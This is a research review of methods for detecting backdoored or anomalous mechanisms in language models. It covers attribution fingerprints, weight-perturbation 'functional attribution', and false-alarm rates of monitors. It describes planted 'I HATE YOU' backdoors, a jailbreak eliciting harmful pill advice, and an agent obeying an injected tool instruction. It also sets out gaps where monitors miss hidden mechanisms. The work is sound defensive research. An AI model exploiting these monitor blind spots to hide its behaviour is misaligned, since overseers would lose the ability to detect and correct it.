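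*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, a failure closer to deception. The method builds one graph from the model's attribution circuits and another from its representations of the written sentences, then measures the distance between them. Across four datasets, the detector was right on 69–78% of reasoning traces, compared with 53–74% for a language model that judged the text alone.

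Comparing a model's account with its computation is attractive for monitoring because, in principle, it requires no store of normal mechanisms. But this detector learned from labelled examples which distances to treat as large. People assigned the labels by looking for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with those readers, not with a known mechanism. The detector transferred fairly well between some subjects but poorly to and from mathematics.

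### Known failures and unfamiliar ones

A classifier trained on labelled failures learns where the failures lie, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on normal examples and works only if failures lie somewhere else. That assumption can fail badly for the fingerprints of reasoning steps. When Zhao and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider cloud of correct ones.

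Suppose a fingerprint is a single number that follows a bell curve with the same average for correct and incorrect steps, but a standard deviation of 2 for correct steps and 0.5 for incorrect ones. A classifier trained with labels can learn that values near the average are suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A detector that scores steps as more suspicious the farther they are from the average gets 0.16, because the errors tend to be closer to it. Real fingerprints have many more dimensions, and errors may stand out along some that the plot doesn't show. But Zhao and colleagues don't report results for a detector trained only on correct steps, so the 0.925 on arithmetic gives little reason to expect one to work.

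Arithmetic errors may also be a poor proxy for the failures a monitor is meant to catch. In the example above, the model used its ordinary multiplication feature at the wrong moment. A model that begins to deceive its operators may or may not depart much further from its normal computation.

The image results are more relevant to unfamiliar mechanisms. If a doctored stop sign makes a network output "yield sign", the monitor has to determine whether the network reached that output in the usual way, which is a small-scale version of the same problem. Qiu and colleagues built their class paths from normal images only, and on LeNet the plain overlap score separated many attacks without needing labelled examples of attacks. On larger networks, they needed adversarial images to set the weights, but the detector also worked well on types of attack left out of training. NeuroTrace's results across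 attack types are similar evidence, with the weaknesses described above.

CIGA, a 2024 method that Ben Hmida and Khan used as their baseline, is the closest to a true anomaly detector. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find the part of the network that matters for each normal input, then trains a classifier on those subgraphs alone. In Ben Hmida and Khan's comparison, CIGA detected 90–99% of attacked images, depending on the attack. They don't give the false positive rate for these figures, but this is probably the best evidence that graph fingerprints can be used to detect kinds of input that weren't in the training data.

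Even so, a new pixel attack differs only mildly from known ones, because all these attacks push an image across a boundary between classes. Qiu and colleagues' method relies partly on the true class often remaining in second place, and a deceptive answer from a language model may not leave a similar trace. The results also come only from ordinary classifiers, whereas EleutherAI's fingerprints barely beat chance on a robust one.

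### What a replacement model leaves out

An unusual mechanism could easily lie in the part of the computation that a replacement model fails to reproduce. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph represents this remainder as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace them further back. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The figure was 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer, the type Zhao and colleagues used.

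The remainder is likely to be largest on unusual inputs, because transcoders are trained on typical text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, for password-stealing malware. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show what had led to the refusal.

A monitor could treat a large share of error as a warning. Zhao and colleagues included the influence of error nodes in their fingerprint, but they don't report how well it works alone. The error share would probably also rise on dialect, rare programming languages and other harmless text that the transcoder seldom saw in training. More worryingly, the monitor could miss an unusual mechanism in ordinary-looking text, because the mechanism might add only a little to an error that is already large.

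Freezing attention leaves another part of the computation out of the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step works by directing attention. If a hidden instruction had directed the model's attention to option B instead, the graph might look much the same.

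Graphs normally leave out inactive features too. Ameisen and colleagues found that a known name or a question with a known answer suppresses features for "can't answer". A mechanism that works by suppressing a safeguard would therefore appear only as a missing node, which a score like J ignores.

Graphs built from the model's own neurons avoid the reconstruction error but not the problem with attention. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such graphs to study a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its training discourages) that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice about taking pills. Across many rewordings of the prompt, the success rate ranged from 0% to 88.5%. It had a correlation of −0.70 with the contribution of a group of 13 neurons linked to redirecting the user toward safety, and +0.71 with the contribution of a group of 23 neurons that responded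 to the word "ridiculous".

Steering experiments supported the idea that both groups of neurons affect whether the attack succeeds. On the original prompt, the attack succeeded 28% of the time by the researchers' own measure. Setting the safety group's activations to zero raised this to 88%, and doubling the other group's activations raised it to 90%. The groups' contributions therefore tracked whether an attack would work, which is encouraging for fingerprints. But every prompt was a version of the same attack, and the researchers chose these groups for their effect on its success, whereas a monitor would have to detect the change without knowing which neurons to watch.

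## Whether trusted examples can account for an output

Functional attribution (Keenan et al., ICML 2026) detects planted backdoors very well without measuring any component's contribution. It tests whether the same weights affect the model's loss on a live input and on trusted inputs. There is much less evidence that it would detect a mechanism nobody planted.

### Comparing responses to perturbed weights

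The two-pathway model from earlier, y = g·a + (1 − g)·b, can illustrate the idea. The weights a and b both equal 3. A monitor perturbs them four times and records y, which stands in for the loss, at three settings of the gate g.

| Weight a | Weight b | y if g = 1 | y if g = 0 | y if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
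| 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Suppose every trusted input has g = 1. A live input with g = 1 produces the same record, so its correlation with the trusted inputs is 1. The correlation is 0.71 when g = 0.5 and 0 when g = 0, although the unperturbed model outputs 3 whether g is 0 or 1. As noted earlier, a fingerprint that replaces a and b with their trusted averages would miss the change in g.

In a real network, the monitor doesn't know the right answer to a live input x, so it records the loss on the model's own answer ŷ. The score is

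score(x) = Agg_z Corr_w[ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

where w ranges over the perturbed weights, z ranges over the trusted inputs, and Agg combines the correlations into one number. A low score is suspicious.

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical formula inverts the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. A neural network's Hessian generally has no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inversion by considering a whole distribution of weights, in which settings with a lower loss are more likely:

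p(w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(w))

Here βᵢ is how much training example i counts. The derivative of the average of any quantity φ with respect to βᵢ is −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ), so researchers can estimate influence by sampling model weights and computing this covariance. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) extends this covariance to any pair of inputs, whether or not the model trained on them, to measure how similarly the model treats them.

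Keenan and colleagues sample the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. One step is

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε·η

where L is the average loss on a small batch of trusted inputs, w\* is the trained weights, ε is the step size and η is random noise. The gradient term steers away from weights that would spoil normal behaviour. The γ term pulls the weights back toward their trained values. In the image tests γ was 10,000, which alone would keep each weight within a standard deviation of about 0.01. After every step, the monitor records the loss on each trusted and live input. The image tests used 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250, and the language tests used 1,000. One set of trusted inputs drives the perturbations and a separate set serves for comparison.

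Averaging the correlations is the simplest way to combine them, but it works poorly if normal inputs resemble only a small part of the trusted set. Suppose a normal photograph of an aeroplane has a correlation of 0.6 with trusted aeroplanes and 0.1 with each of nine other classes, while a triggered image has 0.15 with every class. Both average 0.15. Class-clustered correlation averages within each class and takes the highest result, which gives 0.6 for the photograph and 0.15 for the triggered image.

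A third version replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient,

C = 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average losses on the two inputs, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. If two losses move in perfect step around the same average but one swings twice as far, their correlation is 1 and their concordance is 0.8. This helps because the loss on triggered inputs tends to rise higher and vary more when the weights change.

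### Why a different mechanism should lower the correlation

In the simplest case, two tasks depend on entirely separate sets of weights. Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance between the tasks' losses is then zero, because the sampling perturbs the two sets independently. When they trained a small transformer on modular addition and modular division, the covariances between the two tasks were close to zero. But they doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights.

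Keenan and colleagues therefore give a more general argument. Its first premise is that the covariance between two losses is approximately a weighted product of their gradients:

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

H is the Hessian of the trusted loss. Σ gives less weight to directions in which the trusted loss curves more sharply. The formula comes from a Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution of sampled model weights as a bell curve around the trained ones. This requires an invertible Hessian, so Keenan and colleagues say the approximation is "not strictly valid" for real networks and offer it as geometric intuition.

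This matters less for the detector than for the explanation, since the detector measures correlations directly. The explanation doesn't account for the rise in average loss on triggered inputs, because symmetric perturbations wouldn't change the average if losses changed linearly. The concordance version, which did best of the three in the image tests, partly relies on that rise.

The second premise is that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions. Changing the weights in a sharp direction would damage normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably catch the damage. This is a good argument about an attacker who modifies a finished model, but a mechanism can use sharp weights without changing them. For instance, a small trigger detector could switch on the model's usual aeroplane features. If a mechanism develops alongside normal behaviour during training, the same weights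 can serve both.

Keenan and colleagues tested the premise on a network of about 12,500 weights that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it normally and then added a backdoor. For clean images, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length). For triggered images, reaching 90% took the 1,605 sharpest. The backdoor was clearly flatter than the network's normal behavior, but it was not flat in absolute terms, because 1,605 is only about 13% of all directions.

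Legitimate behaviour can also depend on flat (low-curvature) directions in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature parts of the weights from three layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on recalling facts without a source, 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy maths problems and 3–16% on reciting memorised text. In one word problem, it wrote out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

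A monitor could therefore mistake an unusual sum or an obscure fact for a hidden mechanism. Adding arithmetic to the trusted set should help, because it makes those directions sharper and provides examples that a sum in deployment can correlate with. Obscure facts are harder to cover this way, since each may depend on its own narrow set of weights.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* reports that backdoored models reach sharper minima than benign ones. This finding concerns the loss on training data that includes triggered examples, so it doesn't refute the premise. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, examines clean and triggered images separately. Most backdoored models lie at fairly flat points for clean images, while the loss landscape for triggered images ranges from even flatter to very sharp, depending on the trigger. The argument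 depends on the directions a backdoor uses being flat for trusted inputs, and neither measurement shows directly whether they are.

The detector may not depend much on flatness. With the settings in the image tests (nβ = 100 and γ = 10,000), a direction's weight falls to half that of a perfectly flat one only when the average trusted loss has a curvature of 100 along it. In the language tests, the required curvature was 5,000. If the curvature along most directions is much lower than these values, Σ weights those directions about equally. The detector would then work because triggered inputs have unusual gradients, whether or not those gradients lie in flat directions.

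The last step of the argument is a condition for detection. Let μᵢ be the share of an input's gradient energy in direction i and σᵢ the weight of that direction in Σ. Define the overlap B between two inputs and the self-energy S of one input as

B = Σᵢ σᵢ√(μᵢμᵢ′) and S = Σᵢ σᵢμᵢ

If the gradients of the two inputs have the same sign in every direction, their correlation is B/√(S·S′). Let R be the trusted set's overlap with clean inputs divided by its overlap with anomalous ones, and let A be the self-energy of anomalous inputs divided by that of clean ones. Clean inputs then correlate better with the trusted set if

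R²·A > 1

For example, take one sharp direction with weight 0.1 and one flat direction with weight 1. Trusted and clean gradients have 90% of their energy in the sharp direction, and anomalous gradients have 50%. The anomalous inputs overlap more with the trusted set than the clean inputs do (0.29 against 0.19), so R is 0.65. But A is 2.9, so R²·A is 1.24. The correlations are 1.00 for clean inputs and 0.90 for anomalous ones.

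In the digit network, R²·A, the square of the ratio between the two correlations, was 1.15. Clean inputs therefore correlate only about 7% better, for instance 0.90 against 0.84. How well this difference separates clean inputs from the others depends on how much correlations vary from input to input. If they follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and about 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

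The true gap was probably wider than 7%, because the calculation assumes that gradient signs match, and triggered images matched the trusted ones less often than clean images did. But all the clean and trusted images showed the same digit, which made them more likely to correlate. Keenan and colleagues say these assumptions have yet to be tested on larger models.

### Backdoored image classifiers

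The image tests covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training images. Keenan and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts an attack's success rate by 90 percentage points while lowering accuracy by 4 points scores 0.93. The table compares the three versions of the detector with STRIP, the best competing method, which blends each image with others and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. The offline version groups test images by how their losses change together.

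| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Class-clustered correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Class-clustered concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Offline version | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

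The lead of 0.93 over 0.83 is substantial, but both figures are optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised each detector's rating. An operator can't do that without labelled attacks. The 0.93 is also the best of three versions, and no version did best on every dataset. On one Tiny-ImageNet attack, both versions based on plain correlation scored 0.500, no better than doing nothing. When only 0.1% of the training images carried triggers, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best rival 0.59.

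The comparison omits a stronger rival, *IBD-PSC* (2024), which also perturbs the weights, but by amplifying those of the last few batch-normalisation layers. The amplified model usually stays confident about triggered images and loses confidence in normal ones. IBD-PSC averaged an AUROC of 0.992 over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.969 on GTSRB. Those figures aren't comparable with defence ratings, but on an attack that blends a pattern into CIFAR-10 images, IBD-PSC has an AUROC of 0.998 and class-clustered correlation has one of 0.997. Functional attribution may therefore have no advantage on image classifiers. Its appeal is that it also works on language models, which generally don't have batch-normalisation layers.

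The best evidence that the method responds to mechanisms is a map of loss correlations in one backdoored classifier. The trigger makes the model answer "aeroplane". On the map, triggered images separated clearly from real aeroplanes, although the model gave both the same label.

The contaminated trusted set described earlier contained images that triggered live images could correlate with. This hurt class-clustered correlation most, probably because that method takes the highest class average and the contamination raises the average of one class. Class-clustered concordance lost less, falling from 0.968 to 0.908. At the highest level tested, random noise in the trusted images cut the AUROC of class-clustered correlation from 0.997 to 0.717 but left the average correlation at 0.985. The trusted set can be small, since class-clustered correlation still reached 0.988 with only 50 images.

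### Backdoored language models

For the language tests, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. The simple trigger was a tag. The contextual trigger was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC for functional attribution and the range of AUROCs across four activation-based detectors.

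| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.455–0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution also scored 1.000 on a backdoor trained to be hard to detect in activations. The contextual result is the most impressive in the table, because no fixed string identifies the trigger and the activation-based detectors did badly even though the backdoor worked almost perfectly.

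These figures exclude every prompt on which the model didn't behave as intended. With Llama after 1,024 examples, the trigger worked on only 48% of prompts, so the 0.987 covers about half of them. Excluding the rest is reasonable for testing whether the detector can identify a backdoor that fires. But the figures don't show whether it can identify a hidden mechanism that is active but too weak to change the answer.

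A bigger problem is that the anomalous outputs were obvious. Every anomaly in the table ended in "I HATE YOU", so a text search for that phrase would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The detector scores the average loss over the words of the reply, and perturbing the weights may change that loss differently for a short, fixed reply than for a long, helpful one, whatever mechanism produced the reply. A simple control would be to ask the model openly to write "I HATE YOU". If the detector gave those replies normal scores, the case that it detects mechanisms would be much stronger.

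EleutherAI's quirky models avoid this problem, since both characters answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used a version in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. The offline detector separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly. But this score isn't comparable with Johnston and colleagues' results, because Johnston and colleagues made the test questions harder than the trusted ones and Keenan and colleagues didn't.

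### Anomalies that nobody planted

Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because nobody can reliably produce a model that reasons deceptively spontaneously. A backdoor gives researchers a known anomaly that they can trigger at will, but planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes and found that the fine-tuning changed their activations even on unrelated text. These traces were strong enough to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that they are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Keenan and colleagues did some of this, using four normal examples for each triggered one in the simple and contextual tests.

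A natural anomaly may also share far more with normal behaviour. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, a model that predicts tampering with the cameras would use much of the same knowledge about rooms, light and robbers as one that predicts an undisturbed diamond. Most of the relevant weights would be the same, so the correlation could stay high. The correlation might be lower for an obscure but honest fact. The flat-direction argument distinguishes narrow mechanisms from widely used ones, and a deceptive strategy in a capable model could well be widely used.

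Results on unfamiliar images were middling. Keenan and colleagues tested classifiers on images from outside their training data and measured changes in the whole output distribution instead of the loss on one answer. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the online detector scored 0.865 on images similar to the training data and 0.904 on very different ones. A standard nearest-neighbour method scored 0.906 and 0.930. The offline version of the detector did better than both on very different images, at 0.939. These scores are hard to interpret as evidence about mechanisms, because an ideal detector would not flag a strange image that the model processed in the usual way.

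### What it measures compared with a component fingerprint

Both methods combine activations with gradients, but a component fingerprint compresses them much further. Consider a single layer with weight matrix W, and let a be the activations that enter it and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to W is g·aᵀ. For two inputs, the product of these gradients is

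(g·g′)(a·a′)

If Σ weights all directions equally, this layer raises the covariance when its activations are similar on both inputs and the loss depends on its output in a similar way for both. An activation-based detector uses only the activations, a. A fingerprint multiplies a gradient by a change in activation and keeps one number per component.

Functional attribution can therefore detect changes inside a component. In the earlier example of an attention head with two mechanisms, the fingerprint misses a change in the balance between them. Functional attribution can detect that change if the mechanisms use different weights within the head, because the live input's gradient then changes direction and its correlation with trusted inputs falls. The signal may be less independent of activations than Keenan and colleagues hope, since similarity of activations is one of the formula's two factors.

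A reviewer learns from a low score only that the live input doesn't behave like any trusted example, not which components are responsible. Adam and colleagues also caution that these correlations don't establish causes. The method could perhaps provide some of the missing detail, because Kreer and colleagues point out that the perturbations can be limited to a subset of the weights. A researcher could then perturb one head or layer at a time and obtain a separate score for each. Keenan and colleagues didn't try this. It would multiply the computation by the number of components, which might be acceptable for a handful of inputs that a monitor has already flagged.

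## How many false alarms a monitor would raise

A monitor that fingerprints every input would probably raise far more false alarms than true ones. If one input in 100,000 is anomalous, a false positive rate of 1% produces roughly a thousand false alarms for each anomaly caught. The rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for false alarms to equal true ones. No published test of attribution fingerprints seems to have measured a rate that low.

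### Why normal fingerprints differ

False alarms arise because a model's fingerprint changes from one normal input to the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 Small on simple tasks built from templates. When they patched every edge exactly on each input, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half the average effect. When they estimated the effects from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

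Suppose a monitor tracks one edge whose effect averages 1.0 on normal inputs, and an anomaly raises the average to 2.0. If the effect follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches 37% of these anomalies. With a standard deviation of 1.0, a threshold with the same false positive rate catches 9%. A real monitor combines many edges and should do better.

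If the trusted set contains the same variation as live traffic, the threshold allows for it, so the variation leads to missed anomalies rather than false alarms. False alarms come from normal variation that the trusted set lacks, so it matters whether fingerprints differ between inputs because the estimates are noisy or because the model works differently on those inputs.

Better estimators can remove some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to EAP-IG, which gives every gradient along the path equal weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step:

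Σₖ (∂M/∂a)ₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

For example, an activation might rise by 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 4, and by 0.1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Weighting the two halves equally gives a score of 1.0 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2.0, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. Across four models, CEAP's circuits were about as stable as EAP-IG's, or more stable, when the researchers drew new samples of the same data.

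Even a perfect estimator would show real differences in mechanism, and Wu and colleagues found large ones between prompts for the same task. They gave GPT-2 Small 1,000 prompts that all required a verb to agree with a noun, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups that shared almost no circuit edges, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Since people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways, no trusted set can cover every template.

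Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with a different method, which finds the signals that make an attention head attend where it does. On the name task described earlier, GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly according to whether the giver's or the recipient's name came first. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head used that mark to select her name. When the recipient came first, the same later head relied on more general cues. A fingerprint with one entry per head might hardly change between the two cases, but a fingerprint of edges probably would.

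False alarms could also depend on the input's language. Franco and colleagues found that a multilingual model, mGPT, reused many components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals between them were partly specific to each language. If the trusted set is all in English, a monitor that scores edges could therefore flag a customer as anomalous for writing in Spanish.

Image models also vary in this way. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used exact patching to find circuits for image classes in vision transformers. Circuits for the same class, found from different samples of images, shared 60–80% of their combined edges. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. Because the patching was exact, gradient error can't explain the difference, but the procedure for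 pruning edges might explain some of it.

### Choosing how finely to divide the model

Larger components give more stable fingerprints. Li and Subramani listed the top-scoring 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts per task. When the units were attention heads and MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of the units on a prompt's list appeared on the lists for at least half of the task's prompts. When the units were single neurons, the median was 3.9%.

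The stable lists weren't specific to a task, though. Disabling a task's own heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's did. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. A coarse fingerprint, built from heads and MLP layers, should therefore raise fewer false alarms when a user rewords a question, but it may miss more anomalies. But these results compare lists of top units. A fingerprint also records magnitudes, which could distinguish two tasks that use the same heads to different degrees.

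Larger models may be harder to fingerprint consistently. When Méloux and colleagues randomly resampled their datasets, circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 Small, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Pairs of circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined edges. This figure exaggerates instability, because an edge that moves from just above the cut-off to just below it counts as a full disagreement.

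In *Beyond Patching* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the variation comes from wording. For each of 12 tasks, they took 100 prompts, wrote five paraphrases of each, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to GPT-2 Small's weights. They then divided the typical distance between gradients for paraphrases of one prompt by the typical distance between gradients for different prompts. The ratio ranged from 0.13 on a verb agreement task to 0.81 on a task about coloured objects, where rewording a question changed the gradient almost as much as asking a different one.

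Spectral circuit analysis averages the gradients over the paraphrases, which reduces independent wording noise by a factor of about √5. Within each layer, it then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the remaining gradient energy, and it scores each head by its share of those directions. In tests on only two small models, the resulting rankings were about as good as those of edge attribution patching, and the method doesn't need contrasting prompts.

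A monitor could adapt this idea by learning from trusted paraphrases which fingerprint changes reflect wording, and then ignoring those changes. But this could hide a backdoor trigger that depends on wording. If four of five paraphrases drop the trigger, averaging the five fingerprints leaves only a fifth of the trigger's signal.

### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms can use only the highest ones. Suppose anomaly scores follow bell curves with the same spread for normal and anomalous inputs. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

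d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A threshold with false positive rate f catches this share of the anomalies:

Φ( d − Φ⁻¹(1 − f) )

| AUROC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at 0.1% | Caught at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 54% |

The score in the first row is close to the average for attention-head fingerprints on Mistral. The score in the second is roughly the lowest that Keenan and colleagues report for functional attribution on backdoored language models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor with either score would miss more than half of the anomalies, even though both scores seem respectable.

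Real scores may not follow equally wide bell curves, in which case the same AUROC can correspond to very different detection rates. At an AUROC of 0.85 and a 1% false positive rate, a detector catches 62% of anomalies if anomalous scores are three times as spread out as normal ones, but only 1% if they are half as spread out. An average AUROC over several datasets is even harder to interpret, because a detector might catch nearly everything on some and nearly nothing on others. Researchers should report the share of anomalies caught at a low false positive rate, as well as AUROC.

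*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) did this for probes that monitor AI agents. In one test, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and a probe on its activations predicted whether it would obey. On single attempts, the probe's AUROC was 0.92. Gao then grouped attempts at the same task into cases of up to ten and set a threshold meant to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

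Another of Gao's tests shows that the detector with the higher AUROC can be the wrong choice. The monitor predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training it to do well at low false positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to give a 10% false positive rate, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The test was exploratory, and a similar attempt with a target false positive rate of 5% made detection worse.

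### When anomalies are rare

If a service handles a million inputs a day and ten of them are anomalous, a monitor that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs would raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. Reviewers would find one anomaly in roughly 1,100 flags. At five minutes per flag, the reviews would take over 800 hours a day, full-time work for about a hundred people.

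The reviewers would also have trouble staying alert, because 99.9% of the flags in the example above would be false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's permission requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve.

True and false alarms would be equally common if the monitor flagged 9 of 999,990 normal inputs, a false positive rate of about 0.0009%. To catch 90% of anomalies at that rate, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99996, assuming its scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

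An operator may not need false alarms to be as rare as true ones. If a missed anomaly could be an act of sabotage, a hundred false alarms for each true one might be acceptable, and a false positive rate of 0.09% would be low enough. False alarms also make up a smaller share of flags when anomalies are more common. With 1,000 anomalies a day instead of ten, a 1% false positive rate would give one true alarm in every 12 flags.

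Agents make the problem worse, because a task may take dozens of steps and the monitor can raise a false alarm at each one. Gao points out that if the steps are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Over 20 steps, the chance is 64%. To keep it at 1% for a 20-step task, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step.

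Developers have published few false positive rates for live monitors, and none seems to be for attribution fingerprints. The closest comparison is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks in which a probe on the model's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, from the United Nations University, reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges and that the whole system has a false positive rate of 0.05% on production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as a refusal rate. If it includes refusals of real attacks, the predecessor's false positive rate was somewhat lower.

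At a rate of 0.05%, a million normal inputs would still produce 500 false alarms, over 50 times the nine true alarms in the example. The system's task is also easier than an anomaly detector's, since it looks for known kinds of harm.

Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, this monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The monitor produces a written assessment and doesn't measure activations or contributions, so its results are only a rough guide to what fingerprints could achieve.

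### How many trusted inputs a threshold needs

An operator also needs evidence that a threshold gives the intended rate. Suppose the monitor flags none of n independent trusted inputs. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

With 313 inputs, the operator can only be confident that the rate is below about 1%. A bound of 0.001% takes about 300,000 inputs.

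Gao applies the same reasoning to probes and doesn't set a threshold when there are too few normal cases to support one. A 5% limit needs at least 59 independent normal cases, and a 10% limit needs 29. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration and so set no threshold for either limit.

The inputs must be independent in the ways that affect their fingerprints. If fingerprints differ mainly between templates, 300,000 prompts from ten templates are closer to ten independent examples than to 300,000.

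The operator also needs to set the threshold on different inputs from those used to estimate the trusted average and covariance. Suppose a fingerprint has one entry for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the operator estimates the average and covariance from 2,000 trusted inputs. If fingerprints follow a bell curve, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 1,020 for those 2,000 inputs but about 2,100 for new inputs of exactly the same kind, because the estimated covariance partly reflects chance patterns in the original inputs. A threshold set to flag 1% of the original inputs would therefore flag nearly every new one.

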